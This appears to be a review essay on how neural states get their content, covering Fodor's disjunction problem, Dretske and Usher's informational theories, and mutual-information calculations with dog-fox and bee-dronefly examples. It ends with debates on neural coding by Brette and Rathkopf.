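### Fodor's objection and his alternative

Fodor (1984) named the disjunction problem and gave it its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*. Suppose dogs cause a brain state X, and foxes also cause it when the light is poor. We want to say that X means "dog" and that the response to the fox is a mistake. But if X gets its content from its causes, it might equally mean "dog or fox in poor light", which would make the response correct.

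One can do the same with any other supposed mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists stuffed dogs, LSD, brain tumours and electrodes among the things that might cause X. If we added them all to what X means, every error would become a correct representation of something more complicated.

The encyclopedia entry also describes two of Fodor's objections to the idea that learning fixes the content. One is that learning has no clear end, so nothing separates the period in which X acquires its content from the period in which it can be wrong. The other applies even if learning ends on a definite day. Suppose the child met no foxes in poor light during training. If one had appeared on the last day, it would have caused X, so the training produced a state that responds to dogs and to foxes in poor light. Replying that the teacher was teaching the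 child about dogs would explain the child's meaning by the teacher's, and the theory was supposed to explain meaning without assuming that anyone already had it.

Fodor later proposed a different solution, the asymmetric dependence theory. On this theory, X means "dog" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause X.
2. If anything else causes X, it does so only because dogs cause X, and dogs don't cause X only because the other thing does.
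3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which cause came first.

The second condition is the important one. Foxes cause X only because people mistake them for dogs, so foxes would stop causing X if dogs did, but dogs would still cause X if people became better at recognising foxes. The third condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's experiments, in which a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first. Without this condition, the dog's salivation might count as meaning "food".

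The main objection is that the second condition seems to assume what it should explain. If X already means "dog", it is easy to see why foxes would cause X only because dogs do. But if X is just a pattern of activity in some neurons, it is unclear why foxes' power to produce it should depend on dogs. In a visual cell, a fox at dusk would produce the activity because the light from it resembles the light from a dog. If someone dyed every dog green and the cell stopped responding to dogs, it would still respond to foxes at dusk. Dogs and foxes both activate the cell because it responds to a certain pattern of light. On Fodor's theory, the cell's activity would then seem to mean that pattern of light.

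The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several related difficulties. An electrode could produce the activity whether or not dogs do. People once could not tell the minerals jadeite and nephrite apart, and called both "jade". If either mineral stopped causing someone's jade thoughts, the other would stop too. The dependence is therefore not asymmetric, and the theory can't assign the thoughts either meaning. The entry concludes that philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that determine content from the rest.

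### The same problem in bits

The measures used in neuroscience have exactly the same problem. Suppose an experimenter records from a cell while presenting one animal per trial. Dogs appear on half the trials, foxes at dusk on a tenth, foxes in daylight on a fifth and cats on the remaining fifth. The cell fires for every dog and every fox at dusk, and for nothing else.

The cell fires on 60% of trials, so its response has an entropy of 0.971 bits. If we know that the animal is a dog, we know that the cell fires. If we know that it isn't, some uncertainty remains, because the cell fires on a fifth of those trials. Writing H(q) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q,

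$$I(\text{dog};r) = H(0.6) - 0.5\,H(0.2) = 0.971 - 0.361 = 0.610 \text{ bits}$$

If we know whether the animal is "a dog or a fox at dusk", no uncertainty about the response remains, so the mutual information is the full 0.971 bits. The same calculation gives the scores for other variables.

| Named variable | Probability that it is true when the cell fires | Mutual information with the response |
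|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.83 | 0.610 bits |
| Fox at dusk | 0.17 | 0.079 bits |
| Dog or fox at dusk | 1 | 0.971 bits |
| Dog or fox | 1 | 0.322 bits |

Decoding accuracy also favours the disjunction. Someone who guesses "dog" whenever the cell fires will be right on 90% of trials about whether the animal is a dog, while someone who guesses "dog or fox at dusk" will always be right. Fisher information doesn't apply, because it requires a variable that changes continuously, and dogs and foxes are separate categories.

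By Dretske's definition, the cell's firing doesn't carry the information that a dog is present, because the probability is only 0.83. It does carry the information that the animal is a dog or a fox at dusk, and also that it is a dog or a fox, because the first implies the second. Mutual information is lower for the vaguer description, so it can be used to choose between the two. Dretske's full theory also selects the more specific description. According to Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality*, the theory requires the content to be the most specific thing that the state makes certain. Among the variables in the table, that is "dog or fox at dusk".

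The example is one case of a general result. Let x be a full description of the stimulus and suppose that the response is deterministic, so that r = g(x) for some function g. For any variable s,

$$I(s;r) = H(r) - H(r|s) \le H(r)$$

The variable s* = g(x), or "whatever makes this cell fire", always reaches this maximum, because H(r|s*) = 0. Any other variable that reaches it must also determine whether the cell fires, so grouping its values by whether the cell fires gives s* again. If the cell represents s*, it can never be wrong, because it fires exactly when s* is the case. If an electrode also makes the cell fire, the best variable becomes "dog, fox at dusk or electrode". An unrestricted search for the variable with the most mutual information therefore makes error impossible.

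### Noise, training and odd variables

Real neurons are noisy, which changes the scores. Suppose the cell fires for only a random tenth of the foxes at dusk. "Dog" then has 0.929 bits of mutual information with the response, and "dog or fox at dusk" has only 0.634. Roche and Sober make a similar point about Fodor's claim, in his original argument, that a state is always better correlated with a disjunction than with either half of it. The claim is true if "better correlated" means that the disjunction is more probable given the state, but it isn't always true of statisticians' correlation coefficient or of measures of how much the state raises a probability.

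Even with noise, "dog" isn't the best variable, because the experimenter could instead name each stimulus's chance of making the cell fire, which is 1 for dogs, 0.1 for foxes at dusk and 0 for everything else. This variable has 0.953 bits of mutual information with the response, and no variable calculated from the animal and the lighting has more. The cell fires on a tenth of trials with a fox at dusk, so firing on one of them is unusual, but it isn't a mistake about dogs. The noise also has causes, such as fluctuations in the cell's input, and if the search includes them, the response may become deterministic again.

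One can also state Fodor's objection about learning in these terms. Suppose the experimenter trains a decoder on equal numbers of dogs and cats in daylight. "Dog" and "dog or fox at dusk" are then coextensive variables, meaning that they have the same value on every training trial, and each has 1 bit of mutual information with the response. A later response to a fox at dusk counts as an error if the experimenter's label was "dog", but as correct if it was "dog or fox at dusk", although the cell, the training trials and the fitted decoder are the same. The experimenter's choice of label has the role that the teacher's intentions had in the reply to Fodor.

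An experimenter may have good reasons to leave out a disjunctive variable like "dog or fox at dusk", which nobody would propose before seeing the data, but those reasons don't come from mutual information. Excluding all disjunctive variables would be difficult, because whether a variable looks disjunctive depends on vocabulary. We could write "dog" as a long list of breeds, or invent a single word for the animals that make this cell fire. Some contents may also be truly disjunctive. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of metamers, surfaces that reflect different mixtures of wavelengths but have the same effect on the three types of cone cell in the human eye. They argue that a visual state caused by two such surfaces represents either one or the other, even if one causes it slightly more reliably.

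### Other kinds of indeterminacy

Philosophers have described several other ways in which a state's causes could fail to determine its content. Each has a counterpart in the information measures.

| Kind of indeterminacy | Rival contents | Effect on mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunction | Dog, or dog or fox at dusk | Higher for the disjunction if it is exactly what makes the cell fire |
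| Coextensive properties | Fly, or small dark moving thing | Equal wherever the two always occur together |
| Nearer and farther causes | Dog, or the image of a dog on the retina | Never lower for the nearer cause |
| Fineness of grain | Dog, or a particular breed of dog | Never lower for the finer description |
| Relabelling | Green, or Goodman's "grue" | Equal for all the cases observed so far |

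The standard example of coextensive properties is a frog that snaps at flies. In a pond where flies are the only small dark moving things, the presence of a fly and the presence of a small dark moving thing are variables with the same value on every occasion, so they have the same mutual information with any response. Philosophers have a similar dispute about T5.2 cells in the toad's brain, which fire when something shaped like a worm moves past. The toad then tries to catch it. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, discusses whether the cells represent prey or only a wormy shape. The two usually occur together, but the cells also respond to a red earthworm that toads find distasteful and that Collier doesn't count as prey.

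The choice between nearer and farther causes is the distality problem, and it arises even for organisms without neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down towards sediment that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria upwards to their death. When this happens, the internal magnets misrepresent the direction of low oxygen if that is what they represent, but they are accurate if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field.

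By the data processing inequality, neural activity never has more mutual information with a distant cause than with a nearer cause through which the distant one acts. Artiga and Sebastián raise a similar problem for recent informational theories, with the example of a brain area usually thought to represent faces. Activity there probably depends more closely on activity in the thalamus, which passes on signals from the eyes, than on faces. If a state represents whatever it depends on most, the area would represent the thalamus rather than faces.

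Solving the disjunction problem and the distality problem together is harder than solving either alone. Roche and Sober examined seven basic theories that derive content from probabilities and causes alone, and 240 combinations of them. Some solved the disjunction problem and others solved the distality problem, but none solved both. To pass each test, a theory only had to give the right answer for one set of probabilities, so failing is strong evidence against it. They found another theory that passed both tests, but it compares the squares of two probabilities for no obvious reason, and it fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test.

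Fineness of grain is how much detail a content includes. In the dog and fox example, a variable that records both the species and the lighting has four values and 0.971 bits of mutual information with the response, exactly as much as the disjunction "dog or fox at dusk". The sensitivity measure of Pohl and colleagues does distinguish them, at 0.55 for the four-valued variable and 1 for the disjunction. So sensitivity can be lower for a variable with unnecessary detail, but it is still higher for the variable that makes error impossible.

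The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about predicting the future. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so past observations seem to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as they support "all emeralds are green". One could define a variable for the cell in the same way, as "dog until 2100, fox from 2100 onwards". In every recording made before 2100, this variable has exactly as much mutual information with the response as "dog" does. Recordings made from 2100 onwards could distinguish the two variables, whereas no stimulus could ever distinguish pascals from decibels. But one can always define another variable with a later date.

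### Missing evidence and missing facts

When an experimenter can't tell which of two correlated variables a population responds to, there is usually an answer that the experimenter lacks the evidence to find. In the apple example, there is a fact about how the neurons would respond to a ripe green apple, even if no one ever presents one.

A theory of content can use facts of this kind even if nobody has collected them. Dretske considers a child who is learning what water is. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, but he says the child has learned about water rather than oxygen because the child would not respond in the same way to rust or air, which also contain oxygen. He also says that if every sphere happened to be plastic by coincidence, a brain state could depend on an object's shape without depending on its material. Dretske's theory concerns what would happen in other circumstances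 as well as what did happen in the lab, so many of the ambiguities that trouble experimenters are not serious problems for it.

In other cases, no further recording could separate the two variables. Any flat figure with three straight sides also has three angles, so in every possible stimulus ensemble, "three-sided" and "three-angled" have equal mutual information with a cell's response and equal decoding accuracy. If the cell represents only one of these properties, this can't be because of how its activity correlates with them. Yet someone can believe that a figure has three sides without having thought about its angles. Dretske accepts that beliefs can distinguish properties linked by law, and that the information in a signal can't.

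Whether two properties are coextensive often depends on which circumstances count as relevant. In the frog's pond, flies are always small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. An experimenter can separate the two properties by moving a small dark pellet past the frog. If the frog's cells respond to the pellet, someone who thinks they represent flies will call the response a mistake, and someone who thinks they represent small dark moving things will call it correct. Both could have predicted the response, so the experiment can't settle their disagreement. If they instead agree to consider only the pond, no response there distinguishes the two contents. Dretske admits that the choice of which background conditions to hold fixed when calculating information is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, and the same applies to the choice of which circumstances count as relevant here.

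The disjunction problem differs because the experimenter has already shown the cell foxes at dusk, which separate "dog" from "dog or fox at dusk", and the cell fired. More trials would only strengthen the evidence for the disjunction. For an experimenter who wants to know what makes the cell fire, this is a success, because it shows that "dog" was only an approximation. The result is a problem only for someone who also thinks that the cell misrepresented the foxes as dogs. Measuring more correlations wouldn't explain why the firing was an error, so the explanation would have to be another kind of fact, perhaps about what the cell is for or what the rest of the brain does when it fires.

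## Does a population represent the variable with which it shares the most information?

Neural activity carries information about many things at once. On some theories of content, it represents whichever of them it carries the most information about. This rule drops Dretske's requirement that a signal make its content certain, so a state can occur when the thing it represents is absent. It also resembles what neuroscientists do when they compare candidate variables. But if every variable is a candidate, the dog and fox calculation shows that the best match is "whatever makes this cell fire", and the cell never misrepresents anything. What the activity represents therefore depends heavily on how a theory measures the match and which candidates it allows.

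### Versions of the rule

In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) looks for the causes on which a neural response depends most strongly across all stimulus conditions taken together. He also requires that energy pass between the neurons and the thing they represent. Without this requirement, if two people looked at the same cat, each person's brain activity might depend more strongly on the other's brain than on the cat.

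Eliasmith explains error by comparing what a neuron's activity depends on most across all conditions with what it depends on most on a particular occasion. His example is H1, a blowfly neuron that responds to movement. Across all conditions, its activity depends most on horizontal velocity. When still images flash in quick succession, H1 fires as if something were moving. Its activity then depends most on the flashes, but its content is still velocity, so it misrepresents the flashes as movement.

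The psychologist Marius Usher gave the rule a more exact form in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). On his theory, a state R₁ represents a thing S₁ if two conditions hold:

$$P(R_1|S_1) > P(R_1|S_j) \quad \text{for every other thing } S_j$$

$$P(S_1|R_1) > P(S_1|R_j) \quad \text{for every other state } R_j$$

The "forward" probability P(R|S) is the chance that the state occurs when the thing is present. The "backward" probability P(S|R) is the chance that the thing is present when the state occurs. Both conditions come from the same quantity,

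$$\log_2\frac{P(R|S)}{P(R)} = \log_2\frac{P(S|R)}{P(S)}$$

which is the pointwise mutual information between one state and one thing. (Its average over all pairs is the ordinary mutual information.) When we compare several things for one state, P(R) stays the same, so only the forward probability matters. When we compare several states for one thing, P(S) stays the same, so only the backward probability matters.

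Suppose that one group of neurons responds mainly to dogs and another to mammals of every kind. Dogs might activate the mammal group more reliably than any other animal does, so by Usher's first condition alone, the mammal group would represent dogs. The second condition prevents this, because a dog is more likely to be present when the dog group is active than when the mammal group is.

Artiga and Sebastián also discuss a version by the philosopher Robert Rupert, which uses only forward probabilities and considers only natural kinds, such as biological species.

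All these versions allow errors, even very common ones. Eliasmith considers a bird that often reacts as if a cat were near when none is. Suppose that cats make up 1% of the bird's encounters, and that its alarm state occurs in 99% of encounters with cats and 60% of other encounters. More than 98% of the alarms are then false. The state still represents cats, because its probability given a cat (0.99) is greater than its probability given something else (0.6). Eliasmith proves that "cat" matches the alarm state better than "not a cat" whenever the first probability exceeds the second, however rare cats are.

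### What neuroscientists already do

A physiologist who tries many stimuli on a cell and names the cell after the most effective one is more or less applying Usher's first condition. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, argues that some areas of neuroscience, including research on recognising faces and objects, rely on a theory of content that nobody has stated. According to this theory, which he calls maxMI, a representation's content is the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information. As evidence, he cites methods such as averaging the stimuli that preceded a neuron's spikes, or searching for the maximally informative dimensions described earlier.

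Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, also claims that his theory is close to scientific practice. He cites monkey prefrontal neurons that responded to cats during one task and, after the monkeys learned a new task, to animals with long legs. On his theory, the neurons' content changed when their correlations did, which is probably how most physiologists would describe the result.

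These examples show that researchers use statistical dependence as evidence of what neurons represent. They don't show that neurons represent a variable because their activity statistically depends on it. Similarly, a doctor diagnoses the disease that best fits the symptoms, but having symptoms that fit a disease isn't what it is to have the disease.

Researchers also don't always conclude that a population represents the variable with which it shares the most information. If they did, they would say that every visual area represents the brightness at every point on the screen. If neuroscientists follow maxMI, they must be choosing from a much shorter list of variables.

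### Restricting the candidates

Rupert can exclude "dog or fox at dusk" because it isn't a natural kind. Eliasmith can exclude it because "at dusk" describes a stimulus condition. He compares candidates across all conditions, and a candidate that specifies its own conditions can't be compared in that way.

Suppose the candidates for the cell in the earlier example are dogs, foxes and cats. The cell fires for every dog and for no cats. It also fires for a third of the foxes, because those foxes appeared at dusk. "Dog" has the highest forward probability, so the cell represents dogs and its response to a fox is a mistake.

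The information measure alone did not select "dog", the answer that most people want. On the longer list, "dog" and "dog or fox at dusk" both had a forward probability of 1, and the disjunction had more mutual information with the cell's response. Eliasmith defends "dog" by arguing that a theory of content should use the same categories as our other successful theories, and biology uses the category "dog" while no science uses the disjunction. That is a good reason for a scientist to prefer "dog", but it is less clear how it could make a cell's response an error, since the cell would respond in the same way whatever categories biologists used.

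The answer also depends on how often each condition occurs. If every fox had appeared at dusk, "fox" would have had a forward probability of 1 too. Eliasmith suggests using the frequencies found in nature. Usher assumes a neutral context, in which situations that favour one candidate balance those that favour another, but someone must still decide what counts as neutral, much as an experimenter must choose a stimulus ensemble. A related difficulty is that information theory usually assumes that a source is ergodic, meaning that averages over a long enough sequence match the underlying probabilities. Isaac (2018) argues that possible violations of this assumption suggest a new account of misrepresentation.

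Heemskerk restricts the candidates more systematically, starting with the neural side. Two responses count as different only if the receiver, the later stage that uses the population's activity, can tell them apart. This can change which variable shares the most information with the responses. Suppose a neuron's spike count carries 0.5 bits about orientation and nothing about contrast, while the timing of its spikes carries 0.8 bits about contrast and nothing about orientation. An experimenter who measures both count and timing will find that contrast is the better match. If the receiver only counts spikes, the better match is orientation. Mutual information is calculated the same way in both cases, so the answer changes because of what the receiver can distinguish.

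For variables outside the animal, Heemskerk limits the values to those the animal's senses can distinguish. If an insect's eye can't distinguish two mixtures of wavelengths, they count as one value. Here the restriction adds little to an information measure, because two stimuli that affect the senses identically must also have the same effect on the neurons behind them. But it also means that if an edible insect looks exactly like a poisonous one, the animal can't misrepresent either as the other, because the two count as one value.

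The third restriction is the function of the subsystem that contains the neurons. Heemskerk uses "function" in the philosopher Robert Cummins's sense, in which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, whatever the part's evolutionary history. If a group of neurons contributes to recognising faces, the candidates are variables that could help explain face recognition, such as the distance between the eyes or the width of the mouth. Information can then show which of these facial measurements the neurons follow, but the function has already ruled out the brightness of the screen and "whatever makes these cells fire".

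Heemskerk accepts that functions are necessary for this reason. But one can often describe a capacity in several ways. One could say that the toad cells that respond to wormlike shapes help the toad catch prey, or that they help it snap at wormlike things. "Prey" is an obvious candidate under the first description but much less so under the second. The toad does the same thing under both, so we cannot tell from its behaviour or the information in its cells which list of candidates to use.

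### When most responses are mistakes

Artiga and Sebastián argue that even among sensible candidates, the one that best matches a brain state may not be what the state represents. Their example is the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator has a brain state that makes it avoid bees. The state occurs on 60% of encounters with each insect, and the predator meets four bees for every six droneflies. Most occurrences of the state are then responses to droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián think the state represents bees, because otherwise it would be hard to explain why the predator refuses to eat a harmless insect.

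If the predator met only these two insects, the state would carry no information about which one was present, because the state would be equally likely with either. So suppose that bees are 4% of the insects it meets, droneflies are 6%, and the other 90% never cause the state. The scores are as follows.

| Candidate | Chance of the state when the candidate is present | Chance of the candidate when the state occurs | Mutual information |
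|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.067 bits |
| Dronefly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.108 bits |
| Bee or dronefly | 0.6 | 1 | 0.230 bits |

The predator's brain state tracks droneflies, which mimic bees, better than it tracks bees, and it tracks the disjunction "bee or dronefly" better still, whether measured by backward probability or by mutual information. If bees became more common than droneflies, the state would track bees better than droneflies, although nothing in the predator's brain would have changed. Artiga and Sebastián object that killing some bees shouldn't change what an animal's state represents.

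Usher replies to such objections that we should compare different things by their forward probability, which doesn't depend on how common they are. This is why it didn't matter that cats were rare in the example of the bird's alarm state. In the bee case, however, bees and droneflies have equal forward probabilities. Usher's first condition requires the content to have a higher probability than anything else, so the state represents neither. Artiga and Sebastián add that bees could evolve to look less like typical bees, since they gain nothing by resembling an insect that predators have learned they can often eat. Droneflies would then also have the higher forward probability.

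Usher's theory doesn't entirely avoid the effect of killing insects either. Suppose another of the predator's states responds to bees and wasps, each with a probability of 0.6. By Usher's second condition, only the state that is better evidence of a bee can represent bees. That is the bee-and-wasp state if droneflies are more common than wasps, but it would be the first state if most of the droneflies died.

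Rupert seems willing to accept the surprising answer in a similar case, where females choose mates using a state that correlates better with males of another species. He suggests that the state may represent those males. Artiga and Sebastián reply that it would then be hard to explain the females' behaviour, or why the state exists at all. One could instead say that the predator's state represents bee-looking things, in which case it makes no mistakes about droneflies. That may be right for a simple predator. But people can think about bees as opposed to bee-looking things, and could still do so in a place where most of the insects they called bees were droneflies.

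### Why nearer causes are hard to exclude

A nearer cause shares at least as much information with a neural response as a more distant cause that acts through it, so the rule tends to select contents that are too close to the brain. Eliasmith recognises this and also excludes any cause whose link to the response is part of the brain's own computation. For example, some neurons that control gaze calculate the horizontal position of the eye from an earlier signal for its velocity. Their activity depends closely on the velocity signal, but the brain's computation accounts for that dependence, so Eliasmith says they represent eye position.

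Artiga and Sebastián make three objections to this restriction. Many philosophers define computation as an operation on representations, and on that definition we would have to know which states are representations before applying the restriction. It also fails to exclude nearer causes outside the brain, such as light. And it excludes too much, because some brain states represent other brain states. Eliasmith has a partial answer to the last objection. A person watching a live scan of their own brain can think about the activity on the screen, and the theory allows this because no computation inside the brain explains the link. It is harder to see how the theory could allow one brain area to represent another that it is directly connected to.

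Eliasmith argues that a state that responds to a dog doesn't depend on any particular photons, because each photon disappears when the retina absorbs it, while the activity continues. To name the light instead, one would have to specify all the photons that bounced off the dog just before reaching the eye, and it is simpler to name the dog. He adds that an animal can detect a dog by sight, sound or smell, so no single kind of stimulus accounts for all of the state's activity.

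The second of these arguments is stronger, and a calculation shows how much it can establish. Suppose a dog is present on half of all trials, and on those trials the animal either sees it or hears it bark, but not both, with equal probability. A cell fires in both cases and at no other time. Its firing then has 1 bit of mutual information with the presence of the dog, the distant object, but only 0.31 bits with each of the nearer causes, the dog's image on the retina and the sound at the ear.

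However, the cell also has 1 bit of mutual information with the disjunction "image or bark". If a recording of a bark sometimes makes the cell fire, the disjunction matches the cell's firing better than the dog does. The argument therefore works only if something else has already ruled out disjunctions. The forward probability does not help either, because the cell always fires when the image is present. If the animal occasionally fails to see or hear a nearby dog, the image has a higher forward probability than the dog.

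Roche and Sober found no basic theory that solved the disjunction and distality problems together, and two simple equations show why one that uses the forward probability can't. If two things A and B are never present at the same time, then

$$P(R|A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,P(R|A) + P(B)\,P(R|B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

This is a weighted average of P(R|A) and P(R|B), so the disjunction can never score higher than both A and B. But suppose that a dog D affects the state R only through an image M. Then

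$$P(R|D) = P(M|D)\,P(R|M) + P(\text{not } M|D)\,P(R|\text{not } M)$$

This is also a weighted average, so the dog can't score higher than the image as long as the image makes the state more likely. The averaging therefore counts against distant causes as well as disjunctions.

The backward probability can be higher for the dog than for the image, because a dog may be present when its image isn't. But it has the opposite fault. It can never be lower for "A or B" than for A, because "A or B" is true whenever A is.

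There may be other ways to penalise disjunctions. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, suggest treating hypotheses about meaning as statistical models with adjustable parameters. These could be compared using the Akaike Information Criterion, which favours models that fit the data but penalises each parameter. This would make the appeal to simplicity more precise. But the criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data, and "dog or fox at dusk" predicts the earlier cell's firing perfectly, so the criterion may still favour the disjunction. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, offers another theory based on information measures and claims that it solves the problems of misrepresentation and disjunction. Roche and Sober's results suggest that it is harder for any such theory to solve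 the distality problem as well.

### States that share a content

A rule that selects only the best match has trouble when more than one network should count as representing the same thing. Artiga and Sebastián imagine an object that passes behind a screen while making a sound, and suppose that one network in visual cortex and another in auditory cortex both follow its path. Some psychologists believe that infants perceive such a path better when sight and sound agree. On Usher's second condition, only the network that is better evidence of the path can represent it, so if vision is slightly more reliable, the auditory network doesn't represent the path at all.

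Usher could avoid this by dropping the second condition, but then his theory might again imply that the mammal neurons represent dogs. MaxMI doesn't have this problem because it finds the best match to each representation separately, so two networks can have the same content.

The reverse case, in which one state should have two contents, is harder. If one of two metamers (the surfaces that look alike) causes a visual state slightly more often than the other, Usher's first condition excludes the less frequent cause. Rupert proposed that a state has a disjunctive content if two or more kinds cause it about equally reliably and much more reliably than any other kind. That gives the intended answer for the surfaces, but it also makes the predator's state represent "bee or dronefly", since each insect causes it 60% of the time. The pattern of probabilities is the same in both cases, but the first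 is supposed to be an ambiguity and the second a mistake, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give both answers.

### What makes a state a representation at all

Artiga and Sebastián's last objection is that a best-match rule can identify what a state represents only if we already know that it represents something. Almost everything carries information about its causes. The depth of a footprint has a best match among the properties of the person who left it, but few people would say that footprints represent things the way brains do.

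In *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, Martínez tries to answer this objection using more of information theory. He argues that philosophers have concentrated on how a signal changes the probabilities of states of the world and ignored what happens when a receiver has to reconstruct a situation from a limited signal. Rate-distortion theory deals with that problem. The rate is the number of bits the signal can carry, and the distortion is how far the receiver's reconstruction is from the original.

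In Martínez's model, the world contains two natural kinds, such as two species of predator, each present half the time. Each kind has one main property and four others that each match it with a probability of 0.95, so ten yes-or-no properties describe any situation. The distortion is the proportion of these that the receiver gets wrong. Without a signal, the receiver can only guess, and gets half of them wrong. In the best two-bit signal, each bit indicates whether most of one kind's five properties are present. The receiver then assumes that all five are present or all five are absent.

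According to the model's probabilities, this reduces the errors to about 4%. Removing the remaining errors would take about 2.3 more bits on average. The benefit of adding bits therefore drops suddenly at two bits, and Martínez calls such a point a sweet spot. A signal that reports a single coin toss has no sweet spot, because the benefit of a higher rate declines smoothly until no errors are left.

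Martínez proposes that a signal is a representation if its situation has a sweet spot and the signal belongs to a strategy that comes close to it. This would explain why researchers readily describe the alarm calls of vervet monkeys as representing predators, but see less need to describe an animal's fixed response to a single cue in this way. The proposal also helps somewhat with distality. If each bit depended on just one of the four matching properties, the receiver would get about 7% of the properties wrong instead of 4%. The better strategy combines several signs of a predator, so it is natural to interpret the signal as being about the predator rather than any one sign.

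Pointwise mutual information would not reveal this structure. The model's four possible signals and 1,024 possible situations give 4,096 values, none of which depends on how much each error matters.

The distortion measure sets how much weight each error has, and that weight depends on what the animal does with the signal and what happens to the animal when it is wrong. Martínez counts an error about any of the ten properties as equally bad. If only one property mattered to the animal, the sweet spot would disappear, and so would the representation. A dronefly has a bee's stripes but no sting, so how bad it is to treat one as a bee depends on how much weight the sting has. That weight can't be determined from the signal or from the frequencies of the insects. Martínez thinks that a complete theory of representation will also need biological functions.

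## Does the brain's use of a signal decide what it encodes?

Information measures show what an observer could learn about a stimulus from neural activity. In an experiment, the observer is the researcher, who chose the stimuli and knows which one appeared on each trial. Some critics therefore argue that claims about neural codes describe the researcher's situation rather than the animal's. If they are right, it may be better to study how the brain uses the activity. This might also show which of several correlated variables the activity represents.

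### Information for the experimenter or for the brain

Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argues that a neural code depends on experimental details that aren't in the recorded activity. Suppose a V1 neuron fires ten spikes for a vertical grating at low contrast and ten for a tilted grating at high contrast. An experimenter who has fixed the contrast can work out the orientation from the spike count. A later neuron that receives only the ten spikes can't, because it can't determine the contrast from them.

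*Neural coding*, Brette's (2019) reply to commentators, discusses the spiking cells of the heart. Their firing rate is related to how fast an animal runs, so an experimenter could use it to estimate running speed. Few people would conclude that the heart encodes running speed, but the statistical relation is the same kind as that between V1 and orientation. Two commentators say that the heart example is not a reasonable coding analysis. Brette replies that nobody has explained what makes a coding analysis reasonable.

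According to Brette, de-Wit and colleagues partly agree with him in their commentary. They accept that researchers often concentrate on what an experimenter can decode, and suggest studying what the brain could decode instead. Brette objects that the brain doesn't literally decode anything. An experimenter's decoder turns spikes into a stimulus value such as 45°, whereas later neurons turn spikes into more spikes. If something in the brain had to read and understand those spikes, we would need to explain how it understood them.

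Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, defend coding against a different part of Brette's argument. He claims that a whole organism can have functions but the parts of its brain can't. They reply that biologists routinely assign functions to parts, as when they say that the kidneys clean the blood. Researchers can also define encoding in terms of variables that matter to the animal's survival. Brette also argues that coding assumes a one-way chain of causes, while the brain is full of loops. Barack and Jaegle answer that a series of simple one-way steps can often approximate such a system. These are good reasons to keep studying codes, but they don't show how to choose the variable. Barack and Jaegle acknowledge that researchers still have to determine what the messages contain.

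### Rathkopf's receiver

In *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*, Rathkopf explains how information could be relative to a receiver without being relative to an observer. On his view, the amount of information a neuron transmits depends on what a later mechanism can do with the neuron's signals. That mechanism doesn't have to understand anything, and biologists can find out which signals it responds to differently.

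He imagines a nocturnal animal with one sensory neuron and one motor neuron. The sensory neuron has three possible signals, one for each light level, and the motor neuron controls whether the animal moves.

| Light level | Probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.5 | α |
| Dusk | 0.25 | β |
| Dark | 0.25 | γ |

The light level determines the signal, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the signal:

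$$I(s;r) = 0.5\log_2 2 + 0.25\log_2 4 + 0.25\log_2 4 = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

Now suppose that the motor neuron can't distinguish β from γ. If we count them as one signal r′, each of the two remaining signals has a probability of 0.5, and

$$I(s;r') = 0.5\log_2 2 + 0.5\log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

One could say that the sensory neuron transmits 1.5 bits, of which the animal can use only 1. Rathkopf prefers to say that it transmits 1 bit, and he calls the unused part of the relation an idle correlation. For example, the direction your hair blows correlates with wind direction, but nothing in your body uses the correlation. A cricket's leg hairs also move with the air, but its nervous system uses their movement to detect predators.

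On both descriptions, the motor neuron receives 1 bit. The disagreement is about what neuroscientists mean by the information a neuron transmits, and Rathkopf bases his answer on how they measure it. They estimate noise by repeating the same stimulus and recording how much the response varies. To treat all that variation as noise, they must assume that the neuron's function is to carry information about stimuli of the kind they are repeating. In the experiment by Bimbard and colleagues, for example, V1's responses to the same sound varied with the mouse's movements. That variation is noise if V1's function is to carry information about sounds, but part of the signal if its function is to carry information about movement.

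In a second paper, *What kind of information is brain information?*, Rathkopf adds that correlations are everywhere in a network as connected as the brain. If information were only correlation, a high information rate in a neuron would be unremarkable. Yet researchers treat these rates as measures of performance. A review he cites gives a rate of 133 bits per second for a frog auditory neuron, 90% of what the variability of its spiking would allow.

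His main example is H1, a blowfly neuron that transmits about 81 bits per second. H1 suits his argument because researchers know how the fly uses the neuron's signals. Lesion experiments have shown that H1 tracks the horizontal movement of the image across the eye. It connects to cells that control the part of the flight motor that produces horizontal turns, and there is only one H1 neuron on each side of the brain. So when a fly makes a precise horizontal correction, researchers can be confident that H1's signals affected the flight motor.

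Few neurons are this easy to study. Most contribute a little to many behaviours, so researchers can't tell from an animal's behaviour whether a particular signal had any effect. Rathkopf accepts that when a neuron has several roles that experiments can't separate, there may be no single correct estimate of its information rate. His account is therefore less useful for most of the cortical populations that researchers say encode a variable.

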